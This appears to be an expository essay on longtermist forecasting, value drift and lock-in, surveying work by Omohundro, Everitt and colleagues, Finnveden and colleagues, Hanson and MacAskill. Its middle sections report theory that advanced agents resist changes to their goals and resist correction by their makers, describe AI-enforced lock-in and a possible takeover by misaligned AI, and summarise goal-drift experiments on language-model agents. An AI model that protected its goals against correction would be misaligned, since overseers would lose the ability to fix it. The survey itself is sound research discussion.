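# Will the objective that steers the future stay constant? Value drift, moral progress and projections of long-run utility

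## Two objectives in any forecast of the far future's value

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people today should care particularly about how the far future goes. Its defenders and many of its critics argue using estimates of that future's value. They add up everything good and bad that may happen over thousands, millions or billions of years and ask how much present choices could change the total. The answer depends on how long civilisation lasts, how many beings live in it, and what the people in charge will want. The last of these is the hardest to guess, because values have changed a lot in a few centuries and nobody knows whether they will settle. Writers disagree about whether a civilisation's aims can stay the same for so long, whether changes in them are improvements, and whose aims should decide what counts as a good result.

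### The standard projection

The usual sum has three factors. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes it as

V = Σ P(t)N(t)Q(t)

where t counts periods of, say, a century. P(t) is the probability that civilisation reaches period t. N(t) is the number of morally relevant beings to expect if it does, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that period, again on condition that civilisation gets there. Multiply the three for each century, add up the centuries, and the result is the expected value of the future. (Sittler now publishes as Tom Adamczewski, the name under which Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, credits and extends the model.)

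If the risk of extinction in century i is rᵢ, then P(t) is the product of all the terms (1 − rᵢ) up to t. At a steady risk of 1% a century, civilisation can expect 99 more centuries, and the first 69 account for half of that expectation. Anyone who expects civilisation to last billions of years must therefore assume that the risk will fall almost to zero at some point, perhaps because people have survived every dangerous technology there is to invent, or because settlements around different stars no longer share the same dangers.

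With that granted, the numbers become very large. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, tabulate six scenarios that they take from work by Newberry:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
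| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest one a forecaster takes at all seriously accounts for nearly all of the expected total. A credence of 0.01% in the biological Milky Way scenario alone adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate should be at least 10²⁴, but they also run their argument with 10¹⁴ for readers who are skeptical of galaxy-scale scenarios. A forecast can reach 10¹⁴ even if humanity never leaves Earth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gets this figure by assuming ten billion lives a century and a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the planet stays habitable.

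All of these are counts of lives. They estimate P(t) and N(t) but leave Q(t) to an assumption. Greaves and MacAskill openly assume that people have, on average, lives of significantly positive welfare. That assumption is fairly modest and could hold even if what people want changed a lot. But a billion years is 200,000 times the length of recorded history, and what the average life is like over that time will depend on the goals of the people, or other agents, who shape it.

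### Ranking and steering

Calling the objective constant over that period combines two assumptions, which are easy to confuse because both concern "value". One is about the theory of value used to judge the future, and the other is about the values that guide the people living in it. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* involves both. It represents the future as a curve v(t), the value of humanity at each moment, and takes the total to be the area under it. The height of the curve depends on the forecaster's theory of value. A classical utilitarian would plot happiness minus suffering, while someone else might add art, knowledge or the environment. (Ord does require that value can be added up and assigned to particular times, which rules out, for instance, judging the future by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.) People's guiding values can affect the curve too,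 and Ord lists improving them as one way to raise it.

The *ranking objective* is the standard a forecaster uses to judge futures better or worse. The *steering objective* is what the agents in power at a given time are actually trying to bring about. Given a full description of how everybody lives in some century, the ranking objective fixes the score for Q(t), while the steering objective strongly influences which description will be true.

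The aims of the powerful do not determine everything. Several powers may want different things and fight over them. Sittler attributes lasting wars to failures of coordination, since they are bad for everyone involved and nobody steered towards them. But he also argues that the aims of the powerful matter a great deal. Whoever controls the future can probably make their own lives good, and if life became inescapably bad they could, as a last resort, decline to have descendants. Lives worse than nothing would then mostly belong to beings without control, and how those beings fare depends largely on whether anyone in charge cares about them. Sittler uses farming as an example. People killed some 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds that grow so fast that their bones and legs fail.

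A large population does not guarantee a good future. Greaves and MacAskill consider futures in which an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond humans at nearly every mental task, has taken control, either for itself or as a dictator's appointed successor. More resources and workers help with a wide variety of goals, so even a ruler who wanted the grandest possible temples would have reason to settle the stars. N(t) could therefore be enormous under very different steering objectives, and the value of the resulting world would depend largely on which objective the ruler had.

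*Alignment*, written a(t), is the share of the best achievable value, as measured by the ranking objective, that the steering objective delivers at time t. The period is as good as it could have been if a(t) is 1, worthless if it is 0, and harmful if it is negative. If B(t) is the most value that anyone could achieve in period t, then N(t)Q(t) = a(t)B(t). A forecast that assumes a constant objective uses one guess at a(t) for every period in the sum.

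The definition covers the number of lives as well as their quality because the two may change together. Sittler's model treats number, N(t), and quality, Q(t), as independent across possible worlds, though he concedes that advanced technology would probably raise both. A change of aims could also break this independence by lowering both, since rulers who lose interest in making lives good may also lose interest in creating new ones.

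*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a similar scale called Flourishing. It measures the value of the future, if humanity avoids catastrophe this century, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Flourishing is a single number for the whole future, whereas a(t) can change over time. MacAskill's rough guesses are that the chance of survival is above 80% and that Flourishing is below 10%. If the second guess is right, a forecaster who correctly estimated survival and the achievable maximum but assumed that a(t) = 1 would overestimate the future's value more than tenfold.

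### The founders and the heirs

Suppose a society sets out to fill its region of space with flourishing minds. The founders settle many worlds, and the number of good lives grows for a long time. Many generations later, their heirs have come to value untouched wilderness. They stop settling new worlds, let the cities empty, and guard the planets against anyone who would build on them. They do this competently for the rest of a billion years, believing they are right.

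By the founders' ranking, a(t) starts near 1 and drops to about 0 once the region is empty. By the heirs' ranking, a(t) is low in the early centuries, possibly below 0, because settling a world destroys its wilderness, and it rises to near 1 once the region is empty. Founders and heirs could agree on every physical fact about the billion years and still reach very different totals.

How harshly the founders would score the quiet period depends on what the wilderness contains. Bare rock is worth nothing to them. If there are animals, and the founders count animals as minds, the score depends on how the animals live. Sittler notes in a footnote that trillions of wild animals live on Earth and routinely suffer from predation, starvation and disease. If their lives are not worth living, a civilisation that spreads wild ecosystems to the stars does harm. Heirs who did this would make the founders'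 a(t) negative while believing that they had made the region beautiful.

If a forecaster scores the founders' centuries by the founders' standard and the heirs' centuries by the heirs' standard, alignment stays near 1 throughout, and no change of aims, however extreme, counts as a loss. Some people would defend counting this way, but it is an ethical claim and needs an argument. A forecaster who re-scores Q(t) by whatever values prevail at t, without giving that argument, is assuming the claim is true.

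### What counts as a change of objective

People say that a society's values have changed when it has adopted new factual beliefs, new means to old ends, or new ultimate ends. Any of these changes could produce heirs who leave planets alone.

The heirs might have learned a fact, such as that the unsettled worlds hold creatures that feel and live well, in greater numbers than any city could house. Leaving the creatures in peace would then serve the founders' own end, and the founders would have done the same had they known. Or the heirs might have found a better method. Greaves and MacAskill note that digital minds could live in a wider variety of environments than biological ones and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently, so heirs who moved everyone into machines orbiting the stars would no longer need the ground. The objective itself has changed only if the heirs value the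 wilderness for its own sake and accept fewer flourishing minds to have it, though a visitor would see untouched worlds in every case. One test is whether the heirs would start settling again if the creatures turned out to feel nothing or the machines failed, as heirs who kept the founders' ends would.

Real minds may not keep beliefs, methods and ends separate. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep a goal fixed while it learns facts and adjusts its rules of thumb. Perhaps it could if the goal were stored separately from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit function that scores each outcome. Humans, the only general intelligence we can study, seem instead to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can change. So a society that kept revising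 its methods might come to have different ends without anyone choosing them.

*Value drift* is any change in the steering objective over time, whether for better or worse. The phrase misleadingly suggests decay. Tomasik remarks in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that humans value quite different things from their fish ancestors, and that presumably few would want to go back.

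*Moral progress* is a narrower idea: value change that brings the steering objective closer to a standard that stays fixed as values change. If the standard moved too, nearly every change would count as progress, because a generation generally prefers its new values to the ones it dropped. The fixed standard could be a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, or it could be *idealised values*, meaning what a person or society would value after full information and careful reflection. MacAskill suggests that readers who doubt there are moral facts can take his talk of the correct moral view as referring to roughly these idealised values. Whether the turn to wilderness was progress depends on which society was closer to the standard, not on whether the heirs are pleased with it.

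*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer steering objectives have any real chance of prevailing in the long run. This definition follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a good reason not to use the more obvious definition, a state that society cannot escape. The people in power might be able to change course but never want to. A locked-in society can still change. Its values may include a procedure for revising them, and its institutions may keep changing long after the range of possible long-run outcomes has narrowed. Lock-in has no sharp threshold, since the definition depends on how much uncertainty about which objective will prevail has been removed.

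Lock-in can be deliberate, through *goal preservation*, which means protecting a steering objective from all changes except those acceptable by its own standards. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in might also happen with little dedicated effort in a world where people are immortal and technological development is complete.

### Where the views part

Finnveden and colleagues describe several things intelligent life might do if it survives. Evolutionary pressure could push it towards maximal reproduction. Moral reflection could reliably lead it to some higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. Its choices could stay so uncertain that no one could ever predict the next thousand years. Or its values could stabilise in any of many different forms, depending on what happens early on. They argue that this last outcome is feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely.

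These pictures differ on whether change stops and whether it has a direction. Change in a definite direction need not be an improvement. If a civilisation evolved towards maximal reproduction, its founders, who wanted lives that went well, could find the result nearly worthless.

Disagreement about whose standard should count is different, because no prediction about the steering objective can settle it. MacAskill writes that a person can worry that the future will not match their own values, or the values they would have on careful reflection. Those may be two different standards, since a founder who reflected for long enough might side with the heirs.

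The founders in the example lose nearly everything because their heirs abandoned their end altogether. Suppose the heirs still wanted flourishing minds but had a slightly different idea of flourishing. How much the founders would lose then depends on how wide a range of futures their moral view ranks as close to the best, a question Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss in *No Easy Eutopia*. On an "easygoing" view the range is wide, and the founders could be relaxed about such heirs. A *fussy view* is a ranking objective on which only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. If the founders' view is fussy, heirs who agreed with them about almost everything could still achieve only a small fraction of what the founders had hoped for.

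## The view that a civilisation will fix its objective

Founders with a fussy view have a strong motive to stop their heirs from making even slight changes to the objective. Past founders had the same motive and mostly failed. People who expect the steering objective to become constant think future founders will do better, because intelligent agents generally want to keep their goals and new technology could let them. They also make a probabilistic argument that requires little more than a very long future.

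### Why an agent would protect its goals

The argument about motive comes from research on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One such drive is to protect their goals from modification.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once it is powerful enough, those actions include rewriting its own software, which matters more than most other actions because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm will serve the goal permanently, but even a slightly different goal will make the system behave badly from then on, judged by its current goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books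 and meets an arsonist who suggests it take up burning them. The agent might be content as a book-burner, but it refuses because it has to decide while it still loves books.

He adds that such systems will want to write their goals down as an explicit *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. They will want this because their later versions will also rewrite themselves and will need to know exactly what to preserve. He allows three exceptions, in which an agent might change its utility function. It might have a strange goal about the stored function itself, such as wanting it to read zero. It might delete parts of a very large function to save space if it never expects to use them. Or it might make itself want revenge even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Omohundro credits the last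 case to Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*.

Hibbard turned the argument into a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). An agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain, and measures the gain by its present utility function, will leave that function alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then showed how much depends on the way the agent calculates. Write uₜ for its utility function at time t and π for its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. What they call a realistic agent gives an action a, after a history h, the value

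Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

where h′ is the history once the world has responded, γ is a discount on later utility, and V is the value of everything after that. The agent expects its later actions to follow πₜ₊₁, the policy it will have after any modification, but it scores the results with uₜ, the utility function it has today. Everitt and colleagues compare it with two agents that calculate differently:

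| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy (the result is the same) | gives itself a utility function that awards every outcome full marks |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | does not care whether it modifies itself, so may do so by accident |
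| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have after the change | makes only harmless changes |

One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. The realistic agent predicts that using the bug would make it stop trying to win, and because its current objective is to win, it doesn't use it. The proof extends this to every later step. If a new policy would act worse in any situation that might come up, as judged by the original utility function, then adopting it lowers expected utility. An agent that has chosen well so far will therefore not adopt it.

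The proof covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, knowing what they will do. It doesn't cover changes that others make to it, or changes that nobody recognised as changes of goal, and a lot of value change in human societies has been of these kinds. Parents did not choose for their children to think differently, and conquered peoples did not choose their conquerors' religion. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its makers gave it the wrong utility function. They also note that an agent built to learn its values gradually will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

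### The argument from enough time

Suppose some states of society preserve themselves, and society has a fixed chance p of entering one each year. The chance that it is still outside after T years is (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is one in a million, society has an even chance of entering a stable state within about 693,000 years, and only a one in 22,000 chance of still being outside after ten million. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path during the spin but the ball always ends up in a slot.

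The argument assumes that the yearly chance of stabilising does not dwindle. If a society had a 1% chance of stabilising in the first century, half that in the second and so on, its chance of ever stabilising would be less than 2%. But Finnveden and colleagues think that if many stable states are reasonably likely now and later all become permanently very unlikely, at least some minimal stabilisation must already have happened. That seems right, but the only thing that has stabilised might be a rule against fixing anything else, which would leave the objective free to change.

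Extinction is also a state that preserves itself. A forecaster cannot determine from probability alone whether civilisation will fix its aims or die out first, which aims it would fix, or whether any state other than extinction lasts. Showing that another state would last requires explaining how an objective could survive for millions of years.

### Storing an objective and carrying it out

States have tried to preserve themselves before and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years before other states destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion at home. They argue that AGI, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove each of these causes. A lasting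 institution would first need a record of its objective detailed enough to settle cases its founders never imagined. Written texts are poorly suited to this. The Bible still influences people today, but nobody can find out what its writers would have thought about a technology they had never heard of. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead. These could be emulations of human brains, which people could start up and question at any level of detail, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how to interpret some concept in a wide range of odd cases. The objective could then be as complicated as doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

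A digital mind is a very long string of numbers, and engineers already know how to protect those. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a given digit has a 1% chance of damage between one repair and the next, independently of the other copies. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 repairs. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with seven, about once in three million. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies, and better error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

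Small errors could also accumulate when a mind carries out a long calculation. The remedy is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. If k machines perform each step, the most common answer is wrong with a probability of roughly e^(−ck), where c is a constant that depends on how reliable the machines are. Over w steps, the expected number of wrong answers passed on is then we^(−ck), so k only has to grow in proportion to log w to keep that number constant. A calculation of a billion billion steps therefore needs about twice as many machines per step as one of a billion, and the total work grows as w log w. Finnveden and colleagues trace this result to von Neumann in the 1950s.

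This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once. The institution would need to keep copies in many distant places and replace any that it lost. An accident would then have to destroy all of them at once to erase the objective, and natural disasters on that scale are rare. The worst volcanic eruptions and most asteroid strikes do their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the Sun. Machines with nuclear power or stored fuel could keep running until the dust cleared.

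The stored minds must also want to do what the founders intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for advanced AI. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version of the problem. It could rely on AI of roughly human ability, and if it were already dominant it could use slow and expensive methods to check each system. The founders' values would not have to be copied perfectly either, since founders might accept one slightly inaccurate handover to machines if the alternative was an inaccurate handover to every new generation. But people could deploy AI widely before solving even this easier version, and Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would then probably end up ruling the world.

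The last step is keeping the system loyal while it works. An AI that runs a country has to learn, and learning might change its goals. So the institution would often reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For a hard decision, it would start up fresh copies of the original mind, give them only the information they needed, and ask for a judgment. It could give different copies the evidence in different orders, to check that the order didn't affect the judgment. Systems that had to work for a long time without a reset would have supervisors with less experience of the world, and so less chance to change. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

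### How long its authors think it could last

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about preserving information and fending off disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems could both start out with the intended values and keep them, because they cannot list and rule out every possible source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

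They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long while standing completely still. To last billions or trillions of years, it would have to learn to travel through space, might meet aliens, and would face physical events that nobody has observed, because the universe is only 13 billion years old. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They also give a more cautious estimate of at least a 20% chance that such a society is feasible, which they say the arguments support fairly robustly.

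These are probabilities that a civilisation could fix its objective. To estimate the probability that one will, a forecaster has to multiply by the chance that some group would want to do it, be able to impose it, and do so before anything else settled the matter. Finnveden and colleagues give no number for this chance, but they list possible motives. Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence. A libertarian group might want permanent protection for individual freedom, and nearly everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. If AI made the world very rich, people might also have to give up little of what they cared about to make such arrangements permanent.

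### Immortal rulers, designed heirs and settled stars

MacAskill adds several routes to a lasting objective, some of which do not require a single world power. For example, two rival countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to check that they do.

People might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But death may matter less to political change than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, because most lose power in other ways. To rule indefinitely, an immortal dictator would also need protection against coups and invasions. Copies of Stalin might not provide that protection,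 because, as Finnveden and colleagues observe, copies of a human brain could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness.

Rulers who die could still choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI, made by designers who can decide what they prefer, and parents may one day have similar control over their children's preferences. A dictator with such powers could create citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, and would have little need for secret police. The same technology could fix values in a free society. If moral views improve mainly because young people grow up without their elders' convictions, a generation that designed its children to agree with it would unintentionally end that improvement.

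Living people could also fix their own values. A religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt, and a party loyalist might prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, they would be choosing to become agents that never change their utility function. MacAskill worries that social pressure could push ordinary people to fix whatever opinions were respectable at the time.

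He expects that the outside shocks that used to upset plans will also become rarer. At *technological maturity*, when people have invented every important technology, no new invention can shift the balance of power. If defending territory were also much easier than conquering it, which international relations scholars call *defence-dominance*, whoever held a star system could hold it indefinitely. The first division of the stars would largely decide who owned them permanently. That division could come early, because within minutes or hours the Sun gives off enough energy to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

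Any of these groups could try to secure power for a million years in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can entrench itself for only ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, uses the twenty to secure forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". With each period twice as long as the last, a regime needs only 17 successful periods to pass a million years and 27 to pass a billion. If each period had a 95% probability of success, the regime would have a 42% chance of reaching a million years and a 25% chance of reaching a billion. A regime that could never plan more than ten years ahead would need 100,000 successes in a row to reach a million years, and at the same odds its chance would be practically zero. The conclusion depends heavily on whether a regime can keep using its power to secure ever longer periods of rule, and no past government has done so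 for more than a few doublings. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States could prove an exception if AI-run institutions based on their liberal values come to shape the world.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future are spread, given what is known at the time. The same figure could come from a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century, with nothing settled otherwise, or from many smaller events that each settle a little. Either way, he expects about two-thirds of the variance to remain in 2100, so his estimate supports the view that much could be fixed soon, but it does not justify a forecaster in assuming that everything will be.

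### Drift without error

Error correction ensures that a computer does the calculation it was meant to do. But if a mind hears a new argument, thinks it through without mistakes and comes to want something else, the system will store the new goal as accurately as it stored the old one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is the main reason they are less sure about preventing drift than about storing data.

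Researchers have begun to measure something similar in AI agents based on language models. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had such agents manage a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but never a direct instruction to switch. The drift score was how much smaller a share of the budget went to stocks that served the assigned goal than in a run without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into such stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

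They tested four models with 20 random variations of each set-up. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the hardest setting, but every agent drifted at least a little. The agents seemed to drift partly because, as the record of past actions grew longer, they increasingly continued whatever pattern they found in it.

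Newer models drift less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it with ten random variations and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of the recent models. They then gave these models the history of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, most models recovered much better, so how much drift models inherit depends a lot on the task.

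The inherited drift matters to the lock-in argument because it gives some support to resets. Agents that began with a clean record stayed loyal, while many that inherited a corrupted one did not. But an institution can wipe only the records it does not need, and a government needs its recent records to govern well.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about very long periods. Ten runs of 30 steps make 300 steps. Even if these were independent trials and none showed any drift, they could not rule out a 1% chance of drift at each step, a rate at which half of all agents would have drifted after 69 steps. An institution that reviewed its decisions quarterly would take four million steps in a million years. The agents also chose between two goals with a fairly clear right answer, and their goal was a sentence in their instructions that they had no opportunity to rewrite or protect. The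 studies are therefore weak evidence on whether Omohundro was right.

### Changing concepts and the price of avoiding them

A goal can also drift when the concepts it uses change meaning. Suppose the founders fix the rule that every person has one vote, and later a person can run a thousand copies of her mind. The rule has not changed, but nobody can apply it without deciding what counts as a person, which the founders never considered. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as an especially difficult source of drift.

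Their answer is again to ask fresh copies of the original mind. But the copies would have to learn about the new world before judging it, and this learning might change them. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether such a change is drift or a proper response to new facts depends on the goal. They suggest three signs of trouble. The better-informed copy might contradict something the founders clearly stated. A less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the better-informed copy's conclusions, might be sure that the other copy had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken. The judgment might also depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the copy heard the arguments. Majority votes help if different copies go wrong in different ways. If an argument persuades all of them, the vote will be unanimous and will not show that anything has gone wrong.

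An institution that feared this enough could refuse to hear the argument. It could train a simple AI to recognise dangerous ideas and keep them away from its other AIs, and choose a safe but mediocre option whenever a dilemma seemed to require those ideas. In the extreme, it could stop everyone under its control from doing philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive in this way. But a society that had fixed a mistaken objective could never discover the mistake. They also admit that if serious moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions from many different starting points, only institutions that refuse to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values.

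If philosophy was not the only threat, the institution could also halt technology, so that no new situation ever arose. This is the surest method, and it is why Finnveden and colleagues are so confident about millions of years. But complex life on Earth has only one or two billion years left, and a civilisation that stagnated before it could leave would die there. At ten billion lives a century, a billion years on Earth comes to 10¹⁷ lives, against 10³⁶ in the Milky Way scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate. The civilisation would keep its objective but lose nearly all of the projected total that makes forecasters care about constancy. It could instead halt technology after learning to settle other stars, but until then it would have to rely on the less certain methods to preserve its objective.

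### Many agents, and visitors

Omohundro's argument and the proofs that followed it are about a single agent with a single goal. A society has many people who want different things, and nobody may be able to decide what its future goals will be. Finnveden and colleagues deal with this by assuming a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic power, which could arise if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Without one, rival groups would go on competing, which is part of why Tomasik and the economist Robin Hanson think values may keep drifting.

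A dominant institution would still have citizens with aims of their own. It could use loyal AI for every job it depended on, so that strikes and mutinies would not hurt it, and it could watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour in 2022. They expect the price to fall and AI systems to outnumber people, so that even one AI watcher per person would use only a small part of the economy. They doubt that the institution would need that much surveillance, since it might be enough to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

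They also mention a milder arrangement, in which the institution blocks every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Many people would find this much more attractive than a fixed creed. But it does not give a forecaster a constant objective, because voters with a permanent right to free elections could still pursue different aims over time.

Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to be able to handle any opponent except aliens, who might be stronger at first contact. If territory is easy to defend, each side could keep its own regions and values, but otherwise nobody can say what would happen. On the models they cite, humans will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies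 out of reach, so an institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never have to deal with outsiders again.

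## The view that the objective will never stop changing

Even if every agent kept its own goals perfectly, the goals that steer a world without a dominant institution could keep changing. Hanson, who thinks a world government is too hard and dangerous to attempt for now, describes this problem in *On Value Drift* (2018). He writes that what happens in any region of space and time depends on what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what nature allows. People may welcome changes that come from new possibilities, but they usually want power to stay with values close to their own, and for most of history it hasn't. Hanson thinks values have so far moved in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go.

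In a random walk, each step goes in a direction unrelated to the last, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each generation moved its values by one unit in this way, they would typically be about ten units from the start after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000. Founders cannot count on values returning to where they started. A random walk on a two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about 34%. It falls further with every added dimension, and values can differ in far more than three ways.

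Hanson offers no data for the random walk, and another pattern might fit history equally well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) that society seems to approach an equilibrium that hardly depends on any one generation's decisions. Founders would still lose their influence, but values would stay within some range, and alignment would level off instead of falling towards zero. Tomasik likewise thinks that some moral principles appear in every culture partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. He expects software minds to lack this constraint, since their goals are much easier to edit. Hanson thinks the difference matters less, because he sees no obvious limit to the values that culture can already give humans.

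Drift may also speed up. Hanson argues that many of its causes work at roughly the pace of general social change, which jumped with the arrival of culture, farming and industry. After another jump of that size, any drift rate measured over recent centuries would underestimate future drift. He adds that drift need not trouble people who discount the future heavily, or who care almost as much about values distant from their own. Neither exception applies to founders with a fussy view.

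### Minds, cultures and shares of power

Hanson separates several causes of value change. *Internal drift* happens inside a mind, as when a radical grows conservative with age. *Culture drift* happens when many minds change together. Two other causes don't require anyone to change their mind: *influence drift* is random change in who has power, and *competition* consistently moves power towards those whose values help them win contests.

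The objective that steers a city could change almost completely even if its citizens were immortal and their goals never changed. Suppose sixty citizens want museums, forty want gardens, and each controls a share of the public budget proportional to their wealth. If the investments of those who want gardens do better for long enough, the city will close its museums. An engineer who checked the stored copies of the citizens' goals would still find no errors.

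Hanson accepts that engineers might build competitive AI systems with protected values, coded in a small, separate part of the system and stored in many copies. This could greatly reduce internal and culture drift, but it would not stop influence drift or competition, which change the number and power of the systems without changing their values. The same problem could arise within a single mind. Tomasik describes human brains as collections of competing impulses whose relative strength rises and falls, and he thinks a future AI might likewise be a society of parts with no overall utility function. Protecting the values of each part would then not keep the whole AI's values constant, because the relative strength of the parts could still change.

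Hanson applies the same reasoning to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in a 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill argues that immortal AI could hold its values forever. Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet often change their values a great deal, and that software doesn't die of old age but still changes and decays. Resets and stored copies of the founders' minds could prevent this, but only in an organisation that can't be outcompeted while it uses them. Hanson thinks MacAskill has to assume a "foom" to get such an organisation, meaning that one small computer system suddenly outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson doubts this will happen because most of the value of past innovation came from many small advances, which have become easier for rivals to copy.

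The objection is weaker against a dominant institution that rival powers create by treaty, because this does not require a foom. Hanson worries about this route. MacAskill wants a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and Hanson warns that any central power able to enforce such a period could end up locking in values itself. He expects that even such a power would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, which is a ten-thousandth as long as the Milky Way scenario in Greaves and MacAskill's table.

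Hanson leaves open the possibility that values will stop changing. He distinguishes lock-in by conquest from a slower process in which competition, in a stable universe, eventually makes the fittest values the most common. The steering objective would also become constant at the end of that process, but nobody would have chosen it, and a forecaster could not assume that it resembled the original objective.

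### Selection among perfect copies

Suppose every parent passes on its values without a single error. Values will still spread if the people who hold them have more successors or win more resources. The effect does not have to be large. Take two value systems, A and B, and let B's holders grow 0.1% faster per generation. The ratio of B to A is then multiplied by 1.001 each time, so after n generations

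B/A = (B₀/A₀) × 1.001ⁿ

where B₀/A₀ is the ratio at the start. With generations of 25 years, B takes over on this schedule:

| B's share at the start | B reaches half | B reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at the start | 4,597 generations (115,000 years) |
| 1% | 4,597 generations (115,000 years) | 9,195 generations (230,000 years) |
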